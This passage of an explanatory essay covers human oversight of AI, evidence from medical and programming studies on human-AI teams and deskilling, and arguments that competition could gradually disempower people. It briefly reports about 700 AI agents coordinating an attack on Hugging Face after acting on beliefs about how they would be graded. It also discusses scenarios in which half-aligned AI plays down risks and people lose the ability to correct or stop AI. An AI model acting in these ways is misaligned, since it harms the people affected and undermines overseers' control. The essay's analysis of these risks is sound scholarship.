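| Worker voice | Check when workers learned of the system and what they could block | The employer committed itself before consulting them, or can dismiss their objections without outside arbitration |
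| Accountability | Pick one decision at random and ask who answers for it | Nobody can name a person who had the authority to prevent it and enough time to judge it |

The oversight test covers more than whether a stop button exists. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, says that overseers should be able to override a system without asking a superior, and that stopping it should leave it in a safe state. Liu and colleagues add that noticing a problem achieves little if nobody has the authority to pause the system, and recommend rehearsing for periods when the AI is unavailable. In the hospital, the planted error could be a run of wrong diagnoses, since the aim there is to catch a failing system rather than every bad result.

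The augmentation test has two parts because of Gans's point about education. Good teaching software may let a beginner match an expert, but the beginner also becomes better at working without it, so the software passes. The call-centre script fails if a new recruit reads it as well as a veteran does and neither has learned anything. A system with no workers, like the mine, fails automatically. Liu and colleagues also recommend regularly giving less experienced workers tasks without AI, to show whether AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill.

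That failure does not mean the mine has to close. A community can reasonably give up mining jobs if the miners agreed and the residents' income is secure, but the mine's owner should then say that it is human-centred in some senses and not in others. Giving up oversight and accountability is harder to justify in dangerous work, because a share of the profits does not help anyone stop a machine that is about to cause a disaster. The programmer's employer would fail on accountability because she approved the code too quickly to have reviewed it, which an inspector could see by comparing the time of her approval with the length of the code.

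All this assumes that inspectors can see the records, and companies would have an incentive to prepare for the tests instead of improving the work. The oversight test is also limited for superintelligent AI, because inspectors can plant only errors they understand. A person could pass every drill and still miss the mistakes that only a more capable system would make.

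## How well people supervise and work with AI

Laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. To do that, people need information about the case and about how often the system fails. They also need the competence to recognise a bad answer, the time to look for one, and the authority to overrule or stop the system. If any of these is missing, the rest may not help.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model without knowing how often it failed. The software warned doctors when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nobody evaluated it independently until it was in wide use. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research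 on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, explains that nobody had noticed because doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, and a handful of patients reveals very little about how often a system fails.

### Two minutes or 12 seconds

Suppose a reviewer spends 400 minutes a day checking an AI system's decisions. If the system makes 200 decisions a day, she has two minutes for each, but at 2,000 she has 12 seconds, which may not be enough to read the case. Her employer could restore the two minutes by hiring nine more reviewers, but it probably bought the system to avoid paying for that kind of work.

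She could instead check 200 of the 2,000 decisions properly. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the system makes 20 mistakes a day and she will find about two of them. This doesn't help the people affected by the other 18. But if she picks the 200 at random, within a month she will know fairly accurately how often the system fails, which she could never learn from 12-second glances.

People also find it hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. Radiologists in breast-screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

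Employers can also cut the time reviewers have. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes contractors who grade and correct the output of AI models. One of them, a communications specialist, said that soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. This is only one person's account, but any employer that pays for checking by the hour has a reason to limit the time it takes.

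### People and AI on the same task

Even with enough time, people often fail to improve on what AI does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of them with systems older than today's generative AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

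The same three researchers have now done this for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read the studies, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people working without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone. But people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

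The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The measure also slightly overstates the shortfall, because it compares the combination with whichever side scored better alone, and that side probably had some luck. If people and AI were equal and each group had 50 members, luck alone would produce a shortfall of about 0.08, so most of the 0.35 is probably real. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Results varied very widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

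The failure of people working with AI to match AI alone resembles OpenAI's test for superintelligence, which is whether AI outperforms people who have AI to help them. But OpenAI means the smartest people, and some of these experiments used crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and gained less from AI than other participants did. On the other hand, Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of the AI must have been well behind the models of December 2026.

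In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference tools. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors who used GPT-4 did worse than the model did alone. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed good advice because it contradicted their first impression.

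Sánchez suggests that AI helps more when its advice is easy to check. When software marks a spot on a scan, the radiologist can examine that spot herself, but a diagnosis in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning to check as to reach. No trial has tested this explanation directly, though it fits the results. It also explains why a photographer can supervise an automatic camera.

### Following bad advice

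The doctors with GPT-4 apparently trusted it too little. Automation bias is the opposite mistake of accepting a machine's recommendation and disregarding the evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from new AI software, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

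| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. The drop could be smaller in a real clinic, where screening software makes far fewer mistakes and patients' health depends on the answers.

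An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British cancer-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

Training may not stop AI errors from misleading people. In one study, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI received suggestions from a language model. Some received normal suggestions, while the others received suggestions with serious errors in half of the cases. The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The study had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

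Warning people specifically about machines would probably achieve little, because the same bad advice misled doctors about as badly when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Making people think before they see the answer may help more. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 people in which interfaces that required them to reason for themselves reduced over-reliance, compared with interfaces that only explained the AI's advice. People liked the demanding versions less, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one.

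Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but Sánchez warns that explanations can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both can be true if the AI is usually right, because anything that makes people trust it more will then raise their average score and also make them more likely to follow its mistakes.

### When a reviewer reduces mistakes

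Whether a reviewer helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong answers that she corrects, and *d* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. She reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *d*

In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions but gave the wrong rating in 17.7% of cases where the suggestion was right. At those rates, they would improve on the AI only if it were wrong more than 28% of the time. Inexperienced radiologists would improve on it only if it were wrong more than half the time. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the rating scale has several categories and it is easy to be one off.

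As AI improves, it gets harder for a human reviewer to make its answers more accurate overall. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, she must change fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers to wrong ones. A very good doctor might still disagree with a correct diagnosis more often than that.

However, a reviewer who would add mistakes overall by checking every AI decision may reduce them by checking only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers she sees but spoils 5% of the right ones. If she reviews everything, she removes 100 mistakes and adds 490, leaving 590. Now suppose the AI can flag the 500 decisions it is least sure of, and 100 of these are wrong. If she reviews only those, she corrects 50 and spoils 20, leaving 170 mistakes overall.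 In the same total time, she can also spend 20 times as long on each case.

This works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are better at judging how confident to be, but in this example the AI was sure about 100 of the cases it got wrong. The reviewer would also need to check a random sample of the cases the AI was sure about, to estimate how many mistakes she was missing.

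### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden has tested dividing the work of breast cancer screening between AI and radiologists. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in its screening programme. In a trial of 105,934 women, researchers randomly assigned some to a system in which AI first estimated each woman's risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read scans with low or intermediate risk, two read high-risk scans, and the AI also gave the radiologists advice.

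Sánchez summarises the results, and Gommers and colleagues published the last of them in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary system, and their reading workload was 44% lower. If workload means the number of readings, nearly nine in ten scans must have needed only one radiologist. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both systems correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

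The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. AI support met the trial's standard for being no worse on this measure, but it has not yet been shown to be better.

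The researchers also did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, which suggests a real benefit. This evidence is encouraging but indirect.

This is still the best evidence that people do better with AI when each does a suitable part of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments that divided a task between people and AI, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

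But the trial doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI. The AI didn't read scans alone in either group, so the remaining radiologist could have been making the results better or worse. In some kinds of screening, AI already works alone. Sánchez describes a system that looks for eye disease without a specialist. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it found 87.2% of cases, correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, and met the targets agreed in advance.

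### Losing a skill, or never learning it

People who rely on AI may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported signs of this at four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI tool that points out suspicious growths, and the researchers looked only at examinations done without it. In these examinations, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the tool arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

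Sánchez points out that a change in patients or the season may explain this result, which many people took as proof that AI makes doctors worse. A Norwegian trial found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the change from the first period to the last was not significant. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations, so the software didn't improve their detection, and using it didn't clearly harm their skills.

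The Norwegian trial has the better design, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed each doctor through all three stages. But it could have missed a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish results are consistent with a fall of between 11% and 47%, so the two ranges overlap. The software also hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may have had little reason to depend on it. Beginners may even learn from such software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with it did better examinations later, but the study compared only six doctors.

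For programmers, the worry is more about failing to learn new skills than losing old ones. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library they hadn't used before. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the average score was 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

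Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. Those who handed over the whole job averaged 39% and finished only four or five minutes earlier. Those who kept asking the AI to fix errors did worst, averaging 24% and taking 31 minutes. These groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

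Other experiments show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI improved performance at first but reduced it by about 0.42 standard deviations once people had to work without it. The drop was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. So AI can help people learn or stop them from learning, and an employer who rewards only speed will encourage the second.

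### Beneath, beside or between people

How much supervision people can manage also depends on where a company puts its AI. Asirvatham and Mokski describe three possibilities in their October essay on the future of the firm, which presents their own views, not OpenAI's. The essay relies on existing economic research and has no new data, according to PyTorchKR's detailed Korean summary, *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026).

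AI can work under people, an arrangement one essay calls "the Promoting". In this scenario, every employee gets AI assistants, which at first need as much supervision as interns. Eventually each employee runs something like a small company of AI accountants and lawyers, and acts as its board of directors. The essay's fictional accountant, Jace, leaves the spreadsheets to his agents and does work closer to what his boss did a few years earlier. His company still needs him because the executives don't understand financial data well enough to direct the agents themselves.

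Jace is well placed to supervise his agents because he used to do the work himself. *What will be left for us to work on?* similarly compares office workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. Unlike a crane operator, who can see the load, Jace will see less and less of what his agents do as they multiply. His successors may never have filled in a spreadsheet, because this arrangement removes entry-level jobs.

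AI can also work alongside people, an arrangement called "the Interleaving". A manager of human teams also gets an AI that does the work of a whole team. The company may employ fewer people, but those who remain have broader responsibilities. As long as the manager still has human teams, she can compare the AI's results with theirs.

In "the Layering", AI sits between executives and workers, collects information from the whole company and helps to make decisions at the top. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the AI company 01.AI, already has a similar system, which he describes in *AI agents need middle managers too*. It has access to all his company's records and discovered that two teams had spent three months building the same feature. He says executives can compare its summaries with the original work, but an executive with time to do that often would hardly need the summaries. AI may also end up supervising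 workers, rather than the reverse. Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution* describes a café where an AI agent supervises hiring and scheduling while people make the coffee.

Asirvatham and Mokski think that AI that can do a wider range of tasks is harder to build but easier for a company to adopt. A narrow tool needs workers who understand the task, but an executive can install an AI that runs a whole department. If they are right, workers will have less say over AI as it becomes more capable. Asirvatham and Mokski still expect workers to gain agency overall. That is plausible for Jace, but less so for someone whose shifts are set by an AI.

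Evidence from real workplaces is limited because most studies measure how well people do a task, not how much control they have over their jobs. Liu and colleagues note that in the study of 5,172 customer-support agents, the most skilled agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. They also cite an earlier survey of computer users in 223 organisations. People who felt more strain from technology were also more stressed about their roles and less productive. That survey was not about AI, and people's stress may have made the technology feel like more of a strain.

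One Useful Thing reports that executives keep describing tiny teams that AI has made ten to a hundred times more productive, and that now intrude on the work of legal, marketing and sales departments. The members of those teams have presumably gained a good deal of freedom, possibly at their colleagues' expense. Researchers would have to follow whole companies, not only the people who use AI most, to find out who gains control and who loses it.

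### If people make the results worse

A person can improve an AI's decisions when she knows something it doesn't, such as what a patient told her that morning. She can also improve them when the AI's answers are easy to check, or when she reviews only the cases where it is likely to be wrong. Someone who can't improve individual decisions may still provide accountability, like the head of radiology in the previous section's hospital example, who could suspend a failing system. A reviewer with 12 seconds per decision and no power to stop the system provides neither accuracy nor accountability, but her presence may make the system look supervised.

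As AI improves, human reviewers will make the work more accurate in fewer jobs. Anyone who wants to keep the reviewers will need another reason, such as consent, responsibility or preserving skills.

Some patients in the hospital example might still want the doctor's review, even knowing that it added 100 mistakes. That is a good reason to offer them the choice, but not to impose the review on everyone else.

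Responsibility is a weaker reason for reviewing every decision than it seems. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable both for making a wrong diagnosis by following bad AI advice and for ignoring good advice. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. If doctors become liable for answers they can't improve, they will take the blame for someone else's system. It would be fairer to hold the hospital responsible for choosing and monitoring the system, and the doctor responsible for what she could have noticed.

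The best remaining reason to keep people involved is to maintain their skills. Being able to switch off the AI is of little use if nobody can do the work without it. In the hospital example, reading a random sample of scans would keep doctors in practice, while patients would still receive whichever diagnosis was more reliable.

That practice takes time and produces nothing a customer would notice. Ball worries about companies in which people only slow the business down, as people do while they are keeping in practice. If its competitors stopped paying for practice, a company would be tempted to stop too, and it might not regret that until its own system failed.

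## The argument that competition will push people out of decisions

A company that waits for people to approve its AI's decisions loses time that a rival could save. In his essay on the silent consensus, Ball imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts, allocates capital and manufactures products, all better than rivals' staff do with the help of AI. If people only slow this company down, its managers and owners have a powerful reason to "take their hands off the wheel". If the same thing happens throughout the world economy, Ball thinks markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as the wants of people.

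Some people would hand society over to AI because they expect it to govern better. Ball's owners needn't want that at all. Each of them steps back because a competitor might, and no AI has to seek power. The argument has four premises:

1. AI working alone can run a company better than people working with AI.
2. People who stay involved in the company's decisions slow it down.
3. Slower companies lose to faster ones.
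4. The same pressure acts on whole economies and states.

Even if all four are true, people might recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way of getting it back, so depending on AI or leaving it in charge for a while is not enough.

### Whether AI can run a whole company

AI can outperform every employee of a company on every test and still lose to the company as a whole. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), economists and computer scientists at Google DeepMind, show how with a mathematical model in *Organizing Intelligence*. The model separates competence (how well workers do their tasks) from coordination (how well they work together as a firm grows).

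In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's weaker skill holds it back:

Competence = 2 ÷ (1/average coding score + 1/average writing score)

A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would beat either worker alone, but not the firm. Copies of one AI model can't make up for each other's weaknesses, though a company could combine different models.

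Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings cancel the gains from dividing up the work. If *c* is the average coordination score, output per worker is highest at:

Best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

The coders and writers score 0.75, so their best firm size is six people. The best size rises to about 16 at a score of 0.9 and to 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above, a bigger firm is always more productive, so one AI firm could supply an entire large market.

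In the model, if AI becomes superhuman at tasks but no better at coordination, people who are good at coordinating earn more than specialists because they get more out of very capable machines. If AI becomes superhuman at coordination too, the specialists in the example still find work in a small market, but the coordinators don't. People could therefore still have work but lose the job of managing. The model leaves out owners and votes, though, so a coordinator's pay is only a rough guide to who makes the decisions.

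AI agents have coordinated badly so far. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents made step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Those results are old for this field, but in September 2026 Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together, and the rest to single agents working for a long time.

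The attack on Hugging Face is harder to interpret. Imas and colleagues treat it as a failure of coordination, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how they would be graded. Yet about 700 agents organised the attack through a message board they had improvised. No employer could use that kind of coordination, but it suggests that agents can already work together in large numbers.

So nobody has shown that AI alone can run a large company better than people using AI can. But people could lose influence before AI can do that. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects people's values less and less, people could start losing influence in companies that still employ many of them.

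### What a person's approval costs

Suppose a company spends $50 to check each AI decision, a mistake costs $10,000, and the reviewer catches half of all mistakes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, each check prevents $100 in losses on average, so the company should keep checking. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, each check prevents only $10 in losses, and the company should stop. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) makes the general point that the immediate return to checking AI falls as the AI becomes more reliable, provided that the costs of checks and mistakes stay the same.

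Mistakes may become more expensive, because a company that trusts its AI will give it bigger decisions. If a mistake costs $1 million, having a person check the decision saves an average of $1,000 even when the AI is wrong only 0.2% of the time. Companies that cared only about profit would then take people out of small decisions but keep them in large ones, as long as people could still catch a fair share of the mistakes.

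Some companies do accept this kind of delay. Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The article also describes an eight-month study of an American technology company, where a surge in productivity from AI came with fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making. Tired reviewers catch fewer mistakes, which gives companies less reason to keep human review.

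A company also counts only the losses it has to pay for. If its neighbours would bear most of that $1 million loss, the company will stop checking too soon unless the law makes it compensate them.

Financial trading shows that people can give up individual decisions and still set goals and limits. Programs trade in a tiny fraction of a second, and a firm that had a person approve each trade could not compete with them. People still choose the strategies, set limits on losses and can switch the programs off. This arrangement can fail. In 2012 faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. But keeping people in charge of goals takes little time, and a board that spends two days a year deciding what its company is for hardly slows the company down. Ball's premise is therefore convincing for individual decisions but much weaker for goals and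 limits. The danger with goals and limits is that the board stops understanding what it is approving.

### How hard competition pushes

A company can grow more slowly than its rival and still survive for a long time. For example, two companies might start at equal size, with one run entirely by AI and growing by 10% a year. If keeping people in charge reduces the other's growth to 9%, it still has 43% of their combined business after 30 years. If its growth falls to 2%, it has about 9%. The argument therefore depends on how much human control slows growth, and nobody has measured that for a whole company. Patents, licences and loyal customers also protect slower firms.

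When people lose out, it can happen all at once. In another of Imas and colleagues' examples, human firms are more competent than AI firms, but the AI firms' coordination keeps improving. When it reaches about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper, the human firms close, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs together. In a third example, AI replaces the specialists gradually within a mixed firm, but all of them are gone by the time the AI's task scores have risen by a tenth.

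Both examples assume that nobody will work for less than it costs to run one copy of the AI. If people would accept a quarter of that cost, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the human firms could cut wages and stay in business. They would still face pressure from competition, but they would have longer to respond.

### From companies to societies

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) give a fuller version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers, so they paid them. Cultures that left people unable to support themselves tended not to last. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so they had to offer people something in return. AI could come to compete with people in nearly all their roles, including as artists and companions, and people would then lose influence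 even if no AI sought power.

Each loss could also make the others worse. People who earn less have less influence on politics, and a government that collects little tax from them has less reason to protect their incomes. Culture produced largely by AI might also lead them to think these losses don't matter.

Ball makes the political half of this argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, his August essay on the concentration of power. He describes the modern state as the result of a long bargain with people who could refuse to cooperate, and he worries that rulers will stop needing soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines replaced soldiers and officials, and a government could tax data centres instead of wages, ordinary people would have little to bargain with.

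Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of Ball's argument, since their rulers need less from taxpayers. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and little political power, which fits the argument. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government no longer depends on ordinary taxes. That is only mildly reassuring, because Norway still needs people to staff its army, courts and ministries.

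Pensioners are another apparent counterexample. Most no longer work, but they have a great deal of political influence because they vote. But voting gives them influence only if officials and soldiers respect the result. Today those officials and soldiers are human, and they could refuse to help a government that ignored an election.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how democratic governments might get into this position. Public outrage over selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so governments delegate more to AI. People then lose the ability to do the work, so they can no longer challenge the AI. The change becomes irreversible, and although citizens would still have votes, those votes would no longer decide much.

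This argument is plausible, but it requires all five steps to happen. If each step had an 80% chance, given the ones before, the whole sequence would have about a 33% chance. The step from losing skill to being unable to object looks particularly doubtful, because people can reject a government's results without knowing how to do its work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says he thinks such scenarios leave out resistance. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, possibly before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail can bring down even a sound one. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the expectation of very powerful AI.

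The votes against data centres in November 2026 suggest Jedlička is right that people won't passively go along with the change. But resistance in one country may just move the business to another, and a frightened government might respond to unrest by relying on machines more. He claims only that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, not that resistance would succeed.

### Outlawing the company without people

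Narayanan wants policy to keep AI from owning and running companies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he criticises people who treat this as inevitable and hope that alignment will make it safe, saying they seem to be "against safety, not for safety". He admits that prevention will take hard work, policy and politics.

Existing company law is a starting point for keeping people in decisions. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allows only natural persons to be directors, and British law requires every company to have at least one such director. But Ball's company could obey both rules by appointing directors who sign whatever the AI gives them. These laws require a person to hold the office, and it is hard to prove whether that person is making the decisions.

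A stricter law could list decisions that people must make themselves, such as dismissing staff, borrowing above a certain amount, or giving an AI new powers. Inspectors could check whether the directors had the time and information to decide. Ball has proposed a related principle, that high-stakes AI actions affecting bystanders must be traceable to a responsible person or a "human-controlled organization". This would help victims get compensation but would do less to keep people in charge, because it is unclear whether people would actually control the organisation.

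Limits of this kind work best when they bind every competitor, because a law that bound only one company would mostly help its rivals. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges will stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7%. All trading firms stop together, so none loses business to a faster rival.

A single country can resist competitive pressure better than a single company can, because it can apply its rules to everyone who sells there, as it does with food safety. Those rules would protect its own market, but its exporters would still face foreign rivals that didn't have to follow them, so the rules' success would depend partly on international agreement.

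Ball also worries about evasion. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he prefers industry agreements and incentives over direct regulation, because a ban might drive development underground, as happened with drugs. The comparison fits research better than companies, which are fairly easy to find because they need customers, a bank account and a registered address. It is much harder to tell whether a company's directors are figureheads.

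### Owners who cannot follow their own company

A company without employees would still have owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies should push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He also sees no reason competition would transfer ownership to AI, because a person can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it.

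Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people rather than with no one. He guesses that there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even if researchers solve alignment, but that these are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI will push everyone out, but it offers little comfort to people who own almost nothing, because most people would lose their say whether AI or a small group of people took control. Ball would agree with much of this. He mentions rule by a small number of people as one possible result, and his team at OpenAI regards concentrated power as the most serious long-run risk.

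Ownership may also protect owners less than Davidson expects. An owner who never checks on an AI can still dismiss it, but only if someone or something else can run the company. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose the ability to take over. In its equations, people learn by doing, and they learn faster the more skill they already have. It concludes that once skill is close to zero, even taking the AI away does not restore it.

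That conclusion is too strong. In the same equations, any skill that survives can grow again once people take the work back. The model also omits teachers and books, which real beginners can learn from. But recovery could be slow. If skill doubled every year, a profession that had kept 1% of its skill would need more than six years to recover, and few companies could wait that long.

Liability gives owners only a limited reason to stay informed. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so a company can cause far more damage than its owners pay for. Governments could require companies to carry insurance, and insurers might then insist on human checks, but only while those checks reduced claims. If AI made fewer mistakes without people, insurers would charge companies more for keeping people involved.

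Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their rights. An owner who has lost practical control of a company could appeal to the state, but that would help less if officials have lost practical control of the state in the same way.

### Customers who want people

Customers can keep people in work by insisting on a human singer or therapist, but they are much less likely to keep people in charge. Few patients ask who chose their hospital's scanner supplier, and companies that buy from other companies mostly compare price and quality.

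A label for human-run companies might attract some customers, as fair-trade labels do. It would need inspectors who could tell when a human boss was only a figurehead, and customers would have to be willing to cover the companies' extra costs. This could work for a bakery or a newspaper, but it is hard to imagine it working for a maker of industrial chemicals.

### AI that looks after its users

Davidson's other reply is that well-aligned AI would warn people before they lost control. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the top AI companies, could drift into powerlessness if each had a truthful adviser far more intelligent than any person.

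The trouble is that an adviser can be truthful and still recommend stepping back. Imagine two companies whose owners care about profit and also about staying in charge. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of them:

| | The rival keeps people in charge | The rival steps back |
|---|---|---|
| This owner keeps people in charge | 10 | 2 |
| This owner steps back | 14 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, this owner gains 4 by stepping back. The rival faces the same choice, so both step back and get 6 each, although they would have had 10 each if neither had. Better advice doesn't change this, because neither owner was mistaken.

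An agreement might keep people in decisions. Davidson points out that only a few leaders would need to cooperate, and that they will deal with each other repeatedly. If the two owners face this choice every year, and each would answer a betrayal by stepping back for good, each does better by keeping the agreement as long as next year's outcome matters to them at least half as much as this year's. AI could help them watch for cheating. But the agreement breaks down if one year's lead is enough to destroy the rival, because then nobody is left to retaliate. Fast-moving AI and large numbers of competitors both make a breakdown more likely.

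Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he expected. His scenario has around 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it isn't fully truthful. Most people prefer systems that play down long-run risks, and come to believe that letting AI pursue its own aims is harmless or even good. People who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

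He doubts this scenario mainly because such half-aligned AI might not last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and they would either improve it or turn out to be much more seriously misaligned. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves people time to respond. But the change may not be gradual. In Imas and colleagues' example, human firms disappear as soon as AI firms become cheaper.

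### What would count as evidence

A large retailer could test what human control costs by letting AI run half of its branches, chosen at random, and requiring local managers to approve important decisions in the rest. Ball's premises about companies would look strong if the AI-run branches earned much more for several years, and weak if they earned about the same or if the managers prevented a few very expensive mistakes. Comparing companies that have already handed decisions to AI with those that haven't would be less reliable, because the companies with the best AI will probably do so first.

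Owners could also test whether they are still in control by switching the AI off for a week, or by ordering it to adopt a plan it had advised against. A company that could do neither without collapsing would be close to Ball's example, even if it had a full board of directors. Governments could run similar tests in their tax offices and armies. To test Ball's claim about power, researchers could examine whether governments pay less attention to voters as they rely less on people's taxes and work.

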